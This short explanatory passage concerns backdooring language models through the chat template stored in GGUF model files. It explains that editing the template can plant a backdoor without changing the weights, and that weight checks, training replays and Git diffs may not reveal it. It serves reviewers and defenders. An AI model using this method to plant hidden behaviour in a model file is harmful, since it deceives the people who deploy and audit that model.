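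Reviewers can easily overlook the chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the user's messages and the developer's instructions into the single text that the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that in GGUF, a common file format for models, the template is in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore add a backdoor through the template, without access to the training system.

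A change to only the template in a model file would leave the weights unchanged, and a replay of every training step would still match. A reviewer could find the change by reading a few dozen lines. But the Git diff of a large model file often shows only a changed hash, so the reviewer may have to extract the template from both versions to compare them.
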